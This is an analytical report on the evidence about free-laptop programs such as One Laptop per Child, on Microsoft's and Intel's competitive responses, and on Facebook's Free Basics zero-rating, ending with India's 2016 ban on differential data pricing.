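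At first, the laptops appeared to raise math scores by 0.16 SD per year of use. But this estimate assumed that schools in Montevideo and the provinces would otherwise have improved at the same rate. The researchers had reason to doubt that, because in 2007 the share of inexperienced teachers in Montevideo had fallen by 5 percentage points relative to the rest of the country. When they allowed Montevideo to have its own trend, the math estimate fell to 0.04 SD and the reading estimate was −0.07 SD, neither statistically significant. The math result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.15 SD to a gain of about 0.23 SD, so it is much weaker evidence of no effect than the Peruvian trials.

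School principals were far more certain. In a survey that October, 86% said the program had had a positive effect on learning, and 84% thought it had improved pupils' self-esteem. Test scores did not confirm the gain in learning, though principals may have noticed benefits that the tests missed. Principals are the kind of people a ministry consults, so a launch can win officials' approval even if it does little for its recipients.

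Plan Ceibal had more success with its main aim, digital inclusion. Yanguas estimated that it raised the share of students with a computer at home from 70% to 90% in 2011. She then compared young people who had just missed the program with slightly younger people who had been in it, when both were about 19. The younger group had not stayed in education longer, and those who went to university were less likely to study science and technology and more likely to study social sciences.

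### Why access alone did little

Most children used the laptops, but lessons changed little. Cristia and colleagues note that the XOs in Peru came without software directly linked to the math and language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which activities to use for which lesson. About 70% of teachers in the program schools had attended a 40-hour course, but the training seems to have had little effect. In the 2013 survey, Cueto and colleagues found that teachers in the program were much more likely to have taken a course, but were no better with computers. They used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than other teachers, who reported 3.7 hours.

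Children often couldn't take the laptops home, although national policy allowed it. The government did not replace lost or badly damaged machines, so some principals kept the laptops at school, and some parents feared having to pay for repairs. Thieves took only 0.3% of the laptops in the first trial, and 13% broke down at some point.

In Uruguay, teacher training was optional, and the agency in charge of the laptops reported to the president rather than the education authority. Pupils mostly used the laptops in class to look things up online. Eighty-three percent of principals said that fewer than half of their pupils could connect at the same time.

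If teaching material was what was missing, adding some should help. Uruguay did so in 2013 with an online math platform that covers the national curriculum, adapts to each child's level and explains mistakes immediately, much as AI tutors now try to do. *The Impact of a Mathematics Computer-Assisted Learning Platform* (Perera and Aboal, 2018) compared the progress of 2,143 pupils over three years. Those who used the platform gained about 0.2 standard deviations more in math, and poorer children benefited most. But teachers chose whether to use it, and enthusiastic teachers may have had better results anyway. Perera and Aboal used the same pupils' reading progress to allow for this, but that would not correct for a teacher who was especially good at math.

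Internet access may also matter. Cueto and colleagues contrast their results with those of Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, who studied Peruvian primary schools that went online. Scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else about these schools could explain the gains.

Other research on free laptops is mixed:

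- *What works to improve early grade literacy in Latin America*, a review, combined the Uruguayan study with the Peruvian trials and found a small loss in reading of 0.06 SD. The reviewers advised caution, partly because the Uruguayan data could be biased.
- In Nepal, Sharma studied a pilot in 26 schools and found no significant effect on math and a negative one on language.
- *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* found that a free-laptop program in India improved basic math, especially among poor children, who also spent more time studying. It compared changes over time between groups rather than using a lottery.

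The Indian result suggests that free laptops may sometimes help. But the best evidence, from the Peruvian lotteries, shows that a cheap, sturdy and popular laptop can reach nearly every child in a school without improving test scores.

Governments continued to hand out devices despite the trials' disappointing results. Between 2020 and 2022, Kenya distributed 1.2 million tablets, Peru 1 million tablets, and the Dominican Republic 1.5 million devices. The pandemic had closed schools, so these purchases don't prove that officials ignored the trials, but they do show that the results had not made the idea unacceptable.

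### Intel and Microsoft respond

The XO had an AMD processor and ran Linux, so its success would have threatened both Intel and Microsoft in countries where most people had yet to buy a computer. At first, Intel's Craig Barrett dismissed it as "a gadget", and Microsoft's Bill Gates told people to get "a decent computer".

In 2006, Intel introduced its own small laptop, the Classmate, which it let other manufacturers build. At $230 to $300, it was more expensive than the XO, but Intel donated thousands of machines and ran pilot projects in countries that OLPC was counting on. Libya had planned to buy up to 1.2 million XOs, but its officials worried that the XO lacked Windows and that OLPC would not itself provide repairs, upgrades or teacher training. Intel's offer of donated laptops and training helped persuade Libya to choose the Classmate, according to *One Laptop Per Child*. Intel joined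 OLPC in July 2007 but left seven months later after a dispute with Negroponte.

Microsoft competed on the price of software. In April 2007, it announced a $3 package for schoolchildren that included Windows XP Starter Edition, Office and a math program (Microsoft, 2007). Governments supplying computers to pupils, mostly in low-income countries, could buy it. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, called the offer "philanthropy meets business" and said it would also be good business for the company. He acknowledged that the educational benefits still had to be proved.

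The $3 price resembles the penetration pricing that newcomers use to enter a market, although Microsoft's software already ran on about nine in ten personal computers. If schools had chosen Linux, their pupils might have grown up without needing Microsoft's software. Microsoft limited the offer to government programs for pupils, so it could reach these children without cutting the price for offices and families elsewhere.

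A year later, Windows was available for the XO too. In a joint announcement with OLPC, Microsoft (2008) said that customers had asked for this and that it had spent more than a year adapting Windows to the machine. The governor of Cundinamarca, a region of Colombia, welcomed the agreement because pupils would learn skills that could help them get jobs. The later Peruvian results give this argument some support, since children who practiced on Sugar made little progress on other computers. But those trials did not include XOs running Windows, so it is unclear whether Windows would have done more for children's prospects.

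The agreement also meant OLPC was helping to spread Windows, which its laptop had once threatened. OLPC's founders had favored open software partly on principle, but governments were paying for the machines, and some wanted Windows.

### The netbook boom

The companies that gained most commercially sold to people OLPC had never meant to serve. In 2007, Asustek, a Taiwanese computer maker, introduced the Eee PC, a small, cheap laptop for consumers as well as schools, and sold more than 300,000 in four months. Acer, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and others followed with similar machines, which became known as netbooks. The industry sold 10 million netbooks in 2008, about 27 times the number of XOs Quanta had made by that autumn. Most netbooks had an Intel processor and ran Windows.

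*One Laptop Per Child* argues that OLPC helped start the netbook boom by showing that a laptop could cost less than $200. If so, the charity benefited millions of buyers in rich and middle-income countries, but also created competition that hurt its own sales. But computer parts were getting cheaper, so netbooks might have appeared within a few years anyway. City families could afford netbooks, but few companies could make a profit selling them in remote villages, and they were less suited to dust and unreliable electricity than OLPC's laptop.

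In January 2009, OLPC responded by offering its next design free to any manufacturer, hoping that large companies would get the laptop to poor children for about $75. By then OLPC had lost staff and cut its budget.

Intel and Microsoft gained far more from netbooks than they could have earned from the XO's market. But most people who got netbooks paid for them, and many lived in rich countries where no school had received a donated Classmate or a $3 copy of Windows. The netbook boom is therefore poor evidence that the charitable offers worked. The companies might have supplied most of the chips and software for netbooks even without those offers.

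### Microsoft's fund against Linux

Orlando Ayala, one of the executives who presented the $3 package, had earlier written a memo that forbade losing to Linux "under NO circumstances". He sent it on July 16, 2002, when he was head of worldwide sales, and copied the chief executive, Steve Ballmer. *How Microsoft Warded Off Rival* (Fuller, 2003) is based on internal documents from someone who had received the memo. Salespeople could use the discount fund, officially called the Education and Government Incentive Program, in rich or poor countries, but "only in deals we would lose otherwise". The initial focus was on Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, India and China.

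Bekker's *Newspaper* (2003) describes an example from Ayala's memo, in which a government that favored open-source software was considering 50,000 computers with locally made software at $5 each. In such a case, salespeople could lower Microsoft's price to the royalty it charged computer manufacturers. The fund let Microsoft match a cheap rival in one negotiation and keep its normal price elsewhere.

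Jean-Philippe Courtois, who ran Microsoft's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Fuller the aim of the fund was to be "competitive" in large government and education deals. He said rivals did the same, and that Sun Microsystems was giving its office software to governments and schools. He also said Microsoft sometimes donated software to very poor countries and had trained teachers in South Africa to use it. According to The Seattle Times' *Microsoft Used Discounts Twice in European Deals*, the company's top lawyer, Brad Smith, called the program lawful and the story overblown, and said Microsoft had used the program only twice in Europe since July.

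Microsoft said it was answering a rival's price cuts, but reports differ on which cuts it meant. CRN reports that the spokesman, Jim Desler, named IBM and linked the program to its prices in those regions. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that Microsoft had two funds and that Desler was talking about IBM's consulting prices. A second internal message that Fuller saw did set aside nearly $180 million for discounts on consulting for corporate clients. If Desler meant that fund, his explanation does not account for free Windows in schools.

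The legal issue was whether Microsoft, as the dominant company, was using discounts to exclude a competitor, which European law prohibits. An outside lawyer had warned Microsoft about this in 1998 and advised that short-term discounts were more likely to escape scrutiny. However, *Anti-Linux Incentive Funds Revealed* (2003), a note by industry analysts at Directions on Microsoft, points out that other companies had used similar tactics. The analysts thought that competing with free software might give Microsoft more freedom to cut prices.

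The documents leave little doubt that Microsoft aimed discounts at a particular rival in schools and governments, with poor and middle-income countries as an early focus. It is much harder to tell whether the discounts preserved Microsoft's market share, because the press accounts do not show how often salespeople used the fund outside Europe, how many of those deals they won or what the buyers did when their licenses expired. Two European deals in ten months are weak evidence about the regions where the program was meant to start.

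Even a complete list of deals could mislead readers about whether the discounts worked. Suppose Microsoft used the fund in 20 competitions and won 15. Salespeople had an incentive to describe deals as nearly lost to get a discount, so some of those buyers might have chosen Windows at full price. And if the fund went only to the hardest cases, Microsoft might have won a smaller share of these than of its ordinary deals, even though the discounts helped. A fair test would compare similar governments that did and did not get the offer, and follow them through at least one later purchase.

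Total market share is also inconclusive. Microsoft held at least 90% of the desktop market before the press revealed the fund, and its share would have stayed about the same whether the fund held off Linux or Linux was never a serious threat on the desktop. Libya's choice of the Classmate is better evidence that donations can influence a purchase, because the gifts arrived while officials were deciding. But those officials also wanted Windows and local support, and one decision about school laptops does not show that Intel or Microsoft kept the country as a customer.

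## Did free access to Facebook bring people online, and what did Facebook gain?

Unlike One Laptop per Child, which had nothing more to sell to the children who used its machine, Facebook stood to gain from free access, because anyone it helped to go online could join its social network and see its advertisements. Its program for free mobile access began as Internet.org, and the company renamed the app Free Basics in September 2015 (Kokalitcheva, *Facebook renames its controversial free Internet app, adds dozens of new services*, 2015). By mid-2017 it ran in 63 countries, according to Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017), although India had banned it the year before. Nothias (2020) found it in at least 32 African countries.

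Facebook presented Free Basics as a way to bring people online for the first time. The evidence suggests that most early users were already online, and that free access led many more people to use social media over several years.

### How Free Basics worked

A mobile operator agreed to carry the data without charging its customers. Website owners rebuilt their pages to meet Facebook's technical rules, which excluded JavaScript and heavy media, and applied for approval. Facebook ran proxies, computers that relay traffic between a phone and a website. Anyone with a SIM card from a participating operator could then use the approved sites through the service's app or a phone's browser.

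Sen, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *Inside the Walled Garden*, found that most requests from their phone in Pakistan went first to a Facebook proxy in Frankfurt, then to another in Sweden or Oregon, and only then to the website, even if the website was in Mumbai. Because all traffic passed through its proxies, Facebook could keep records of how people used other companies' sites. Global Voices, an international group of writers who cover digital rights, reported that Facebook collected such records even for people who were not logged into Facebook. The privacy terms, as quoted in Human Rights Research Center's *The Cost of Meta's Free Basics* (2026), covered users' phone numbers, devices, mobile operators and the outside services they searched for or used.

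The operator paid for the data. Facebook said the sites were simple and used little data, so operators could afford the offer. It also argued that trying the internet would help people see why mobile data was worth paying for, and operators hoped to sell it to them.

An operator that gives away data has to sell some later, but Facebook can earn advertising revenue from people who never buy any. The program could therefore be profitable for Facebook even if its partners lost money on it.

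### Slow pages and few local sites

Sen and colleagues built two websites, a news digest and a set of school lessons, and got Facebook to approve them for the free service, so they could observe traffic at both the user's end and the server's end. With each of two Pakistani operators, they downloaded a 3-megabyte file 300 times over the free service and 300 times over a paid connection, and repeated the test the next day.

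Paid downloads were 4 to 12 times faster than free ones. Facebook's proxy limited free traffic to about 150 kilobits a second, but phones typically received 120 kilobits a second with one operator, Telenor, and 20 with the other, Zong. Both networks were much faster for paying customers, so the researchers concluded that the operators were probably slowing the free service further. At these speeds, a 100-kilobyte page takes about 7 seconds to load with Telenor and 40 seconds with Zong.

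When Sen and colleagues presented their results at Facebook's headquarters, the Free Basics team was surprised by the operators' limits. A company that relies on partners in 60 countries may not know what service its users are getting. The slow speeds gave customers a reason to buy data, which would have benefited the operators whether or not they intended it.

In spring 2017, members of Global Voices tested the app in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. They found that no version adequately served its country's languages. In Pakistan and the Philippines, both highly multilingual, the app was available in only one local language. The app had few independent news sources or public services and no email, and it repeatedly prompted people to log into Facebook. It sorted outside services into two tiers and showed only the first on its opening screen. Most sites in the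 first tier came from American companies. In Mexico, the only local site in that tier belonged to the foundation of Carlos Slim, who controlled the operator. In Kenya, a job site on the opening screen could not be used without paid data.

Facebook replied that the report contained "significant inaccuracies", but the statement quoted by Nieman Lab does not specify them. It also said that a small group of contributors in a handful of countries could not speak for the millions who had benefited. That objection is fair when applied to claims about what users thought of the service, but weaker against the findings about languages and local sites, because one careful tester can establish what an app contains.

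Global Voices also called the app's limits "largely artificial" and suspected that Facebook had set them to collect more data. The study by Sen and colleagues partly contradicts the claim that the limits were artificial. Of the requests from about 47,000 visitors to the researchers' own two sites, 28% came from very simple browsers, mostly Opera Mini, which need stripped-down pages. In Pakistan the share was 51%. But about 40% of all requests came from modern smartphones that could have shown ordinary pages.

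The need for simple pages does not explain why Facebook chose the sites. In 2020 it began testing another service, Discover, which displayed any website as text, up to a daily data limit. The Web Foundation welcomed this as an improvement on Free Basics (*Facebook launches 'Discover' to provide free data*, 2020). The Next Web (2020) reported that some operators in Peru allowed 10 megabytes a day. Discover still sent people's traffic through Facebook, but it shows that the company could limit the operators' costs without deciding which websites poor people could read.

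### A survey of people already online

Between December 2015 and February 2016, the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed 1,000 mobile internet users in each of eight countries: Bangladesh, Colombia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. *Mobile Data Services* (2016), its report on the survey, found that 10% had used a zero-rated service at least once. The share was about a fifth in Bangladesh and the Philippines, 4% in India and below 1% in Nigeria.

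Only 12% of these zero-rating users had first gone online with a zero-rated service. By the time of the survey, 28% had stopped using zero-rating and paid for all their mobile data. Another 35% used both free and paid services, and the remaining 37% relied on the free service or public Wi-Fi. The most common reason for starting to pay, given by 34%, was to reach sites or apps that were not free. Almost 15% had found the free service too difficult to use, for example because they couldn't tell what was free.

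The figures cover all kinds of zero-rating, including free Twitter and WhatsApp as well as Free Basics. Only about 800 of the 8,000 people surveyed had ever used a zero-rated service, and about 100 of those were new to the internet. The 15% figure for new users in India represents about six people.

A more serious problem is that everyone in the sample was a mobile internet user at the time. Suppose that 1,000 people try a free service, of whom 300 have never been online before. A year later, 200 of those 300 have lost interest or can no longer charge their phones, while all the experienced users are still online. A survey of internet users would then give a misleading picture:

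| | People who tried the service | People a later survey could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Already online before | 700 | 700 |
| New to the internet | 300 | 100 |
| Share who were new | 30% | 12.5% |

In this hypothetical case, the survey would understate the share of newcomers by more than half. It would also overstate the share who moved to paid data, because it would miss the people who gave up. A4AI acknowledged that its respondents were more likely than the general population to be male, educated and well-off, and that a survey of poor or rural people might find more use of zero-rating.

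The 28% who had moved to paid data also can't all be counted as new customers for the operators. Most zero-rating users had been online before, so many had probably paid for data before too. They may have used the free service when they ran out of money and gone back to paying afterwards.

Still, the survey suggests that free services did not mainly serve people who had never been online. Zero-rating users were about twice as likely as others to have little or no primary schooling, but 42% had been to college. For many users, free data seems to have been a way to stay online.

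### Six years of free access in Africa

In *Connecting the Unconnected*, Hatte, Loper and Taylor (2024) studied a longer period in 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. They collected details of 28 agreements between Facebook and African operators, the first from mid-2014. They then combined the positions of each operator's masts with detailed population maps to work out where people could get Free Basics each year.

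They then matched these maps to about 63,700 interviews from 2014 to 2021 by Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys African public opinion. Among people without access to Free Basics, 21% got news from social media at least a few times a month. They estimated that access raised this share to about 30% after three years (a 44% increase) and to about 43% after six (a 105% increase).

The interviewers asked about news on social media in general, so the answers leave out people who used Facebook only to chat with relatives and include people who read news on other networks.

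The estimate may also be biased by other differences between places with and without access. Hatte and colleagues compared people with and without access in the same country and year, adjusting for age, education, internet coverage and brightness at night, a rough sign of local wealth. They did not compare each place with its own past in this part of the study. The operators that joined the program tended to serve larger communities, where social media might have spread faster anyway. The effect grew with each further year of access, which is consistent with a real effect but also with Free Basics having reached the fastest-changing places first.

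Social media was also spreading without Free Basics. Good Authority's *Africans are embracing digital media but they're wary of the downsides* reports that in 16 African countries the share of people who got news online at least a few times a week rose from 22% to 38% in about five years. Hatte and colleagues compared people within the same year, which removed the part of this growth that a whole country shared.

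Their study was mainly about elections, for which they used a stronger design, a difference-in-differences comparison of constituencies. At the first election after Free Basics arrived, women were no more likely to win. At the second, after roughly six years of access, a woman's chance of winning the seat had risen by 22.4 percentage points relative to constituencies without the service.

Women had won only 11% of the races in the data, so an effect of this size would triple their success. That seems a lot to expect from a basic version of Facebook, and the estimate is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 42 points. Most of the women who gained were first-time candidates for established parties. The share of women also rose across whole regions, so the parties were not simply moving female candidates into the constituencies with Free Basics.

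The later version of the paper, Hatte, Loper and Taylor (2025), covers 8,814 races instead of 8,360. It also finds that more women won, but only after one electoral cycle. The effect depended on fair elections and was larger where the traditional press was less free. Hatte and colleagues attribute the effect to contact with people and content from more progressive places, because social media users who had such contact held more egalitarian views about women in politics.

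### How few newcomers can go with rapid growth

The two studies measured different things at different times, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether Free Basics made much difference. A4AI asked its questions when many of the free offers were less than two years old, and the African estimates show a much larger effect after six years than after three.

A4AI also asked how people had first gone online. Someone who had used the internet a few times in a café in 2012 might start using Facebook every day once it was free. That person would count among A4AI's 88% who were already online, and would also add to the growth that Hatte and colleagues found.

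Other people may have joined because of the free service without ever using it. For example, a woman might buy her first data bundle to see photographs posted by her brothers, who joined Facebook because it was free. A survey would classify her as a paying customer who had never used the free service, although she would not have joined without it. A study of everyone in the area can detect this network effect, which a survey of the free service's users would miss.

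Neither study establishes how many people came online because of Free Basics. Facebook claimed to have brought in more than 25 million who would otherwise have stayed offline, and the Benton Institute's *After Harsh Criticism, Facebook Quietly Pulls Services From Developing Countries* reports that nearly 100 million people came online through the wider initiative. But many of these people might have come online a little later anyway, because phones and data in their countries were getting cheaper every year.

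### Household spending in Colombia

At first, Tigo was the only operator in Colombia to offer Free Basics. For someone at the poverty line, even 100 megabytes a week would typically have cost more than a tenth of their income. *Access & Excess* (Sayer, 2018) compared poor households within reach of a Tigo mast with similar ones that only other operators covered. The households answered detailed surveys in 2010, in 2013, and in January 2016, a year after the launch.

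Households close to a Tigo mast became more likely to have an internet connection, by up to about 16 percentage points relative to other households, and the difference shrank with distance. This suggests that free access brought some families online within a year. But the share of households with internet had already been growing faster in Tigo's areas before the launch, by about 3 points over three years, so Free Basics may not explain the whole increase. Even in these areas, only 24% of households reported having internet access afterwards.

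Sayer studied whether social media made people spend more on things they could show off, such as clothes, grooming, entertainment and vacations. Among families that got online because of the program, the share of spending on such things rose by an estimated 12.2 percentage points, which would almost double the earlier share of about 14%. Sayer rightly calls the evidence tentative. In three narrower comparisons of households near the edge of Tigo's coverage, the estimates ranged from −1.6 to 5.1 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

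Total spending showed no clear change either. Sayer had thought better information about jobs, benefits and farming might lead families to save or spend differently, but found no convincing evidence that it did. A year may be too short for such effects to appear. A family that spends more on clothes is not necessarily worse off, unless it cuts back on something more important or goes into debt.

### What Facebook gained

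Facebook gained many users. The Record puts the number of people using Facebook's free-data programs at about 300 million. Facebook credited the programs with helping to add around 10 million new users a month in the second half of 2021, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Nothias cited in a post for LSE. These are the company's own figures.

In South Africa, Cell C began to offer Facebook and its Messenger service free in July 2015. Vodacom followed in January 2017 with Facebook Flex, which let customers switch between a free and a paid version. *Instagram joins SA's zero-rated revolution* (Mogotlane, 2026) reports that the number of South African Facebook users rose from 14 million to 16 million between 2016 and 2017. By 2018, according to market researchers there, poor South Africans were as likely to use Facebook as rich ones. The researchers attributed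 this to both free access and Facebook Lite, a version of the app for cheap phones, but their figures don't show how much each contributed.

A poor user may bring in little advertising revenue but can still make Facebook more useful to people whom advertisers pay more to reach. An office worker in Johannesburg, for example, has more reason to use Messenger if relatives in the countryside can reply for free.

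It is less clear whether Facebook captured these markets, because the published studies of Free Basics don't follow users after free access ends. TikTok has since become a strong competitor for young South African users, even though Facebook had a long head start and mobile operators offered it for free.

### Data charges for a free service

Some users of the free service ended up paying for it. In July 2021, operators were charging users of Facebook's free-data products an estimated $7.8 million a month, up from about $1.3 million a year earlier, according to internal company documents cited in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet. People Got Charged Anyway* (Scheck, McGinty and Purnell, 2022). Slashdot's *Facebook Promised Free Internet Access, but Users Got Charged Anyway* (2022) quotes these figures, which the company had adjusted for purchasing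 power.

In free mode, the Facebook app was supposed to hide videos and other paid content or warn people before they opened it. Engadget's *Meta's 'free' internet is costing people money in developing countries* explains that software faults sometimes stopped it from doing either, and the operator charged anyone who opened the content. Facebook called this problem "leakage". Many of the people charged had prepaid plans that cost a few dollars a month. ETCentric's *Facebook Caught in Fee Controversy for Free Mobile Service* reports that they often found out only when their balance was gone, and that Facebook had known about the faults for months without correcting them.

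The $7.8 million a month averages less than 3 cents for each of the 300 million users, but the charges fell only on people who opened paid content by mistake. If that was one user in a hundred, each lost about $2.60 a month, a serious amount for someone whose plan costs a few dollars.

The money went to the operators, so Facebook may have had no financial reason to cause the problem, but it also had less reason to fix it quickly. Four years earlier, Global Voices had found a Kenyan site in the free app that led straight to data charges, which suggests that Facebook could have looked for such faults sooner. Facebook later said the problem had "largely been addressed".

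### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against free access to Facebook concerns Myanmar, where the army killed and expelled members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2016 and 2017. People used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. The Human Rights Research Center, citing Amnesty International, argues that Free Basics sped up Facebook's growth there and so contributed to genocide.

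The number of Facebook users in Myanmar rose from 2 million in 2014 to 30 million in 2017, according to the Benton Institute. But the state-owned operator introduced Free Basics only in mid-2016, so it can't explain the growth before then. General internet access was also expanding rapidly.

IGCC's *Social media alone isn't making us more intolerant* points out that the army, rather than civilians stirred up by social media, was mainly responsible for the violence against the Rohingya. The army had carried out similar campaigns against them in 1978 and 1991–92, before Facebook existed, and religious groups and offline media spread similar messages. This makes it less likely that Facebook was necessary for the attacks, though it may still have made the public more willing to accept them.

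An economist's study of ethnic conflict in Myanmar, summarized in GDELT Project's *When Facebook Is the Internet*, used differences in mobile coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. This measure works better in Myanmar than elsewhere because many people there used the internet mainly through Facebook. Across the country, access was not associated with more frequent or more intense ethnic conflict, but there was suggestive evidence of a link in the region of the Rohingya crisis.

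That exception matters more than the average because the accusation against Facebook is about one conflict. Most of Myanmar's long-running ethnic conflicts may have had little to do with Facebook, but the study doesn't rule out that Facebook contributed to that one. It also can't show that Free Basics was responsible, because mobile coverage gave people access to the paid version of Facebook as well as the free one.

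Free access could have made false stories more dangerous if readers could see a post but not afford to open other websites to check it. A Global Voices report on the Philippines was headlined "On Facebook's Free Version, Fake News is Even Harder to Spot". No study has measured this effect in Myanmar, where local users said Free Basics ended abruptly.

### From Free Basics to "basic mode"

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has given up much of its work on internet access. In early 2022 it began to close Express Wi-Fi, a separate program of cheap paid hotspots (TechCabal, *Meta quietly shuts down its low-cost internet program across Africa*, 2022). That December, The Verge Today (2022) reported that Meta had also dissolved its Connectivity division, which had worked on drones and satellites, amid about 11,000 job cuts.

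Free Basics seems to have outlived the division. The Human Rights Research Center wrote in September 2026 that Free Basics still ran in more than 55 countries, but cited no source. The Next Web had already given a figure of 55 in May 2020, so the Center's number may be out of date.

Meta still offers free data under other names. In Nepal, the operator Ncell introduced a free "basic mode" of Facebook with text and pictures, along with Discover, according to NepaliTelecom. In December 2026, Meta and the operator Telkom introduced a similar offer for Instagram in South Africa. Eligible customers whose data has run out get 30 megabytes a day to browse, read and send messages. They have to pay to post, make calls or hear the sound in videos.

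Discover is close to what people told A4AI they wanted. When asked which limits they would accept on free data, 82% preferred a cap on time or volume to a restriction on which sites they could visit. Instagram's basic mode is also capped, but it works only inside Meta's own app. Telkom is offering it to customers who already use Instagram and have run out of data, and the app shows them a banner advertising more data.

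## Why did India ban Free Basics while African countries let it spread?

India had about a billion people offline in 2013, which gave Facebook more potential users there than in any other country it could enter. In February 2016, India's telecom regulator outlawed the kind of pricing that Free Basics depended on. Over the next three years the service spread through Africa, where almost no government stopped it. The difference was in political acceptance rather than popularity, since Indian users had not abandoned the service and most Africans had no say in whether it came.

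### From launch to consultation

Facebook launched Internet.org in India in February 2015 with the operator Reliance Communications. According to the timeline in *Internet Freedom*, a single app gave free access to 38 websites. A wider dispute over network neutrality soon followed. In March, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked for comments on how to regulate internet services that compete with operators' own. In April, the operator Airtel announced Airtel Zero, which would let app makers sign up to offer their content free to its customers. The Indian online shop Flipkart was in talks to join, but pulled out after angry users gave it poor ratings. TRAI received more than a million responses to its consultation.

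Much of this opposition came from Save the Internet, an informal group of programmers, journalists and lawyers. *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) reports that they complained that Facebook chose the websites on Internet.org without explaining how, favored Western services over Indian ones, and used a name that made the app sound like a nonprofit offering the whole internet. Facebook responded by admitting any service that met its technical rules and changing the name to Free Basics. These changes didn't address the activists' main objection, which was that some websites would be free while the rest cost money.

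In December, TRAI held a second consultation, on whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different websites. Its *Consultation Paper on Differential Pricing for Data Services* (2015) also asked what safeguards such prices would need and whether there were other ways to provide free access. The paper suggested that operators could give customers a little free data to use on any website, or that website owners could refund visitors for the data they had used.

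TRAI also warned that people using a "free" service could run up charges by opening an outside link or a video. Without a data pack, they might pay up to 100 times the usual rate. Years later, Facebook staff described the same problem in internal documents.

### Two campaigns

Facebook advertised heavily under the slogan "Save Free Basics" and urged its Indian users to send TRAI a prewritten message. Opponents also had a website for sending comments. Waging Nonviolence reports that one opposing group, the Free Software Movement of India, organized about 30 protests, including one outside Facebook's office in Hyderabad.

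In *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, a column for the Times of India, Zuckerberg (2015) compared the service to public libraries, which "don't contain every book, but they still provide a world of good". He described a farmer named Ganesh who had used it to check the weather and crop prices. He also wrote that Free Basics wasn't about Facebook's commercial interests and that its version of Facebook carried no advertisements. In 2017, Ime Archibong, Facebook's director of product partnerships, was franker about Africa, saying the company had wanted "to get out in front of it early" and establish a presence there.

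Nikhil Pahwa, a Save the Internet volunteer, replied to Zuckerberg in the same newspaper. According to Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's Free Basics App* (2015), he asked why Facebook had not chosen a form of free access that respected network neutrality, and pointed out that another operator, Aircel, had begun to offer the full internet for free. Zuckerberg's comparison with libraries leaves out this option. Free access to a few sites is better than none, but people might prefer free access that they could use on any site.

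TRAI received about 2.4 million comments. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders* (2016) gives the numbers that came through each main channel:

| Channel | Comments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| "supportfreebasics.in" address | 1.35 million | 56% |
| Facebook's mail system | 544,000 | 23% |
| Save the Internet and similar forums | 484,000 | 20% |

Nearly all the comments from Facebook's mail system (544,000) and the other address (1.35 million) supported Free Basics, and together they outnumbered those from Save the Internet and similar forums by almost four to one. Facebook still lost, so the number of comments can't explain the decision. Both campaigns relied on templates, but most of the comments from Save the Internet and similar forums answered TRAI's questions. TRAI mentioned only one comment from Facebook's mail system that did. The comments from the other address gave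 the senders' phone numbers but no names.

In January 2016, TRAI sent Facebook a letter rebuking it for its "self-appointed spokesmanship" for millions of Indians, according to BuzzFeed News' *Brutal Letter To Facebook Shows Indian Regulators Are Fed Up*. TRAI said the campaign was turning a consultation into "a crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". The advertising may also have hurt Facebook because critics cited its cost as evidence that the company's motives were not philanthropic.

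### The rule of February 2016

On February 8, TRAI prohibited operators from charging different prices for data depending on the content. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) also bars indirect ways of doing this, such as refunds or contracts with other companies. The rule has three exceptions:

- Operators may cut prices for emergency services, or during a grave public emergency, if they tell TRAI within seven working days.
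- The rule doesn't cover closed networks that don't use the internet, unless an operator uses one to get around the rule.
- Customers could keep packs they had already bought until the packs expired, for at most six months.

Operators may still give away data that works on any website. TRAI can fine an operator that breaks the rule 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees (about $75,000 at the time). That is little for a large operator, but TRAI can also order it to withdraw the offer. The rule sets no penalty for companies like Facebook that supply the content, but Free Basics couldn't continue without an operator to carry its data for free.

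TRAI's main argument was that if operators charged different prices for different sites, they would shape what hundreds of millions of first-time users in India knew of the internet. It thought such pricing might not matter much in a country where most people already had access. It didn't think clearer information would solve the problem, because people can't judge the internet until they have used it. TRAI also doubted that people who couldn't afford data would move on to paid access. It worried about small companies that had less bargaining power with operators, and cited the constitutional right to receive a range of views.

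The United States and the European Union judged such offers case by case, while Chile and the Netherlands had banned them. TRAI considered case-by-case review but decided that it would leave companies unsure of what was legal, make every investigation expensive, and favor those with money for lawyers. Its ban is clear, but it also forbids offers that few people would object to. For example, an Indian operator couldn't provide free access to Wikipedia alone, even though Wikipedia is a nonprofit without advertisements.

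### Is a limited internet better than none?

The best argument for zero-rating is that free access to something familiar, such as a social network, lets people who have never been online and see no reason to pay try the internet without risking money. In its January 2016 filing to TRAI, Facebook cited research that more than half of Indians without internet access saw no need for it. Facebook argued that a small daily data allowance for any website would serve them less well, because 5 megabytes would run out after a few ordinary pages and new users wouldn't understand the limit.

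Zero-rating can also help a small operator compete. If a large operator can always undercut it on the price of data, free access to a popular service may be its only way to attract customers. Facebook pointed out that it charged neither operators nor websites, and that any operator could join. It proposed an exception for noncommercial services, with independent oversight, and said it would welcome TRAI making its promise of no advertising legally binding. A ban would immediately take a service away from its users to prevent harm to competition that opponents of zero-rating feared but that might never happen.

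African researchers with no product to promote made a similar case. *Much ado about nothing?* (Gillwald, Chair and colleagues, 2016) examined Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and drew on prices from 50 African countries. Nothias reports that the researchers concluded zero-rating could help people with little money get online. They thought regulators should not prohibit it where it increased competition, for example when a smaller operator offered it. Their defense was more limited than Facebook's because it depended on each country's market.

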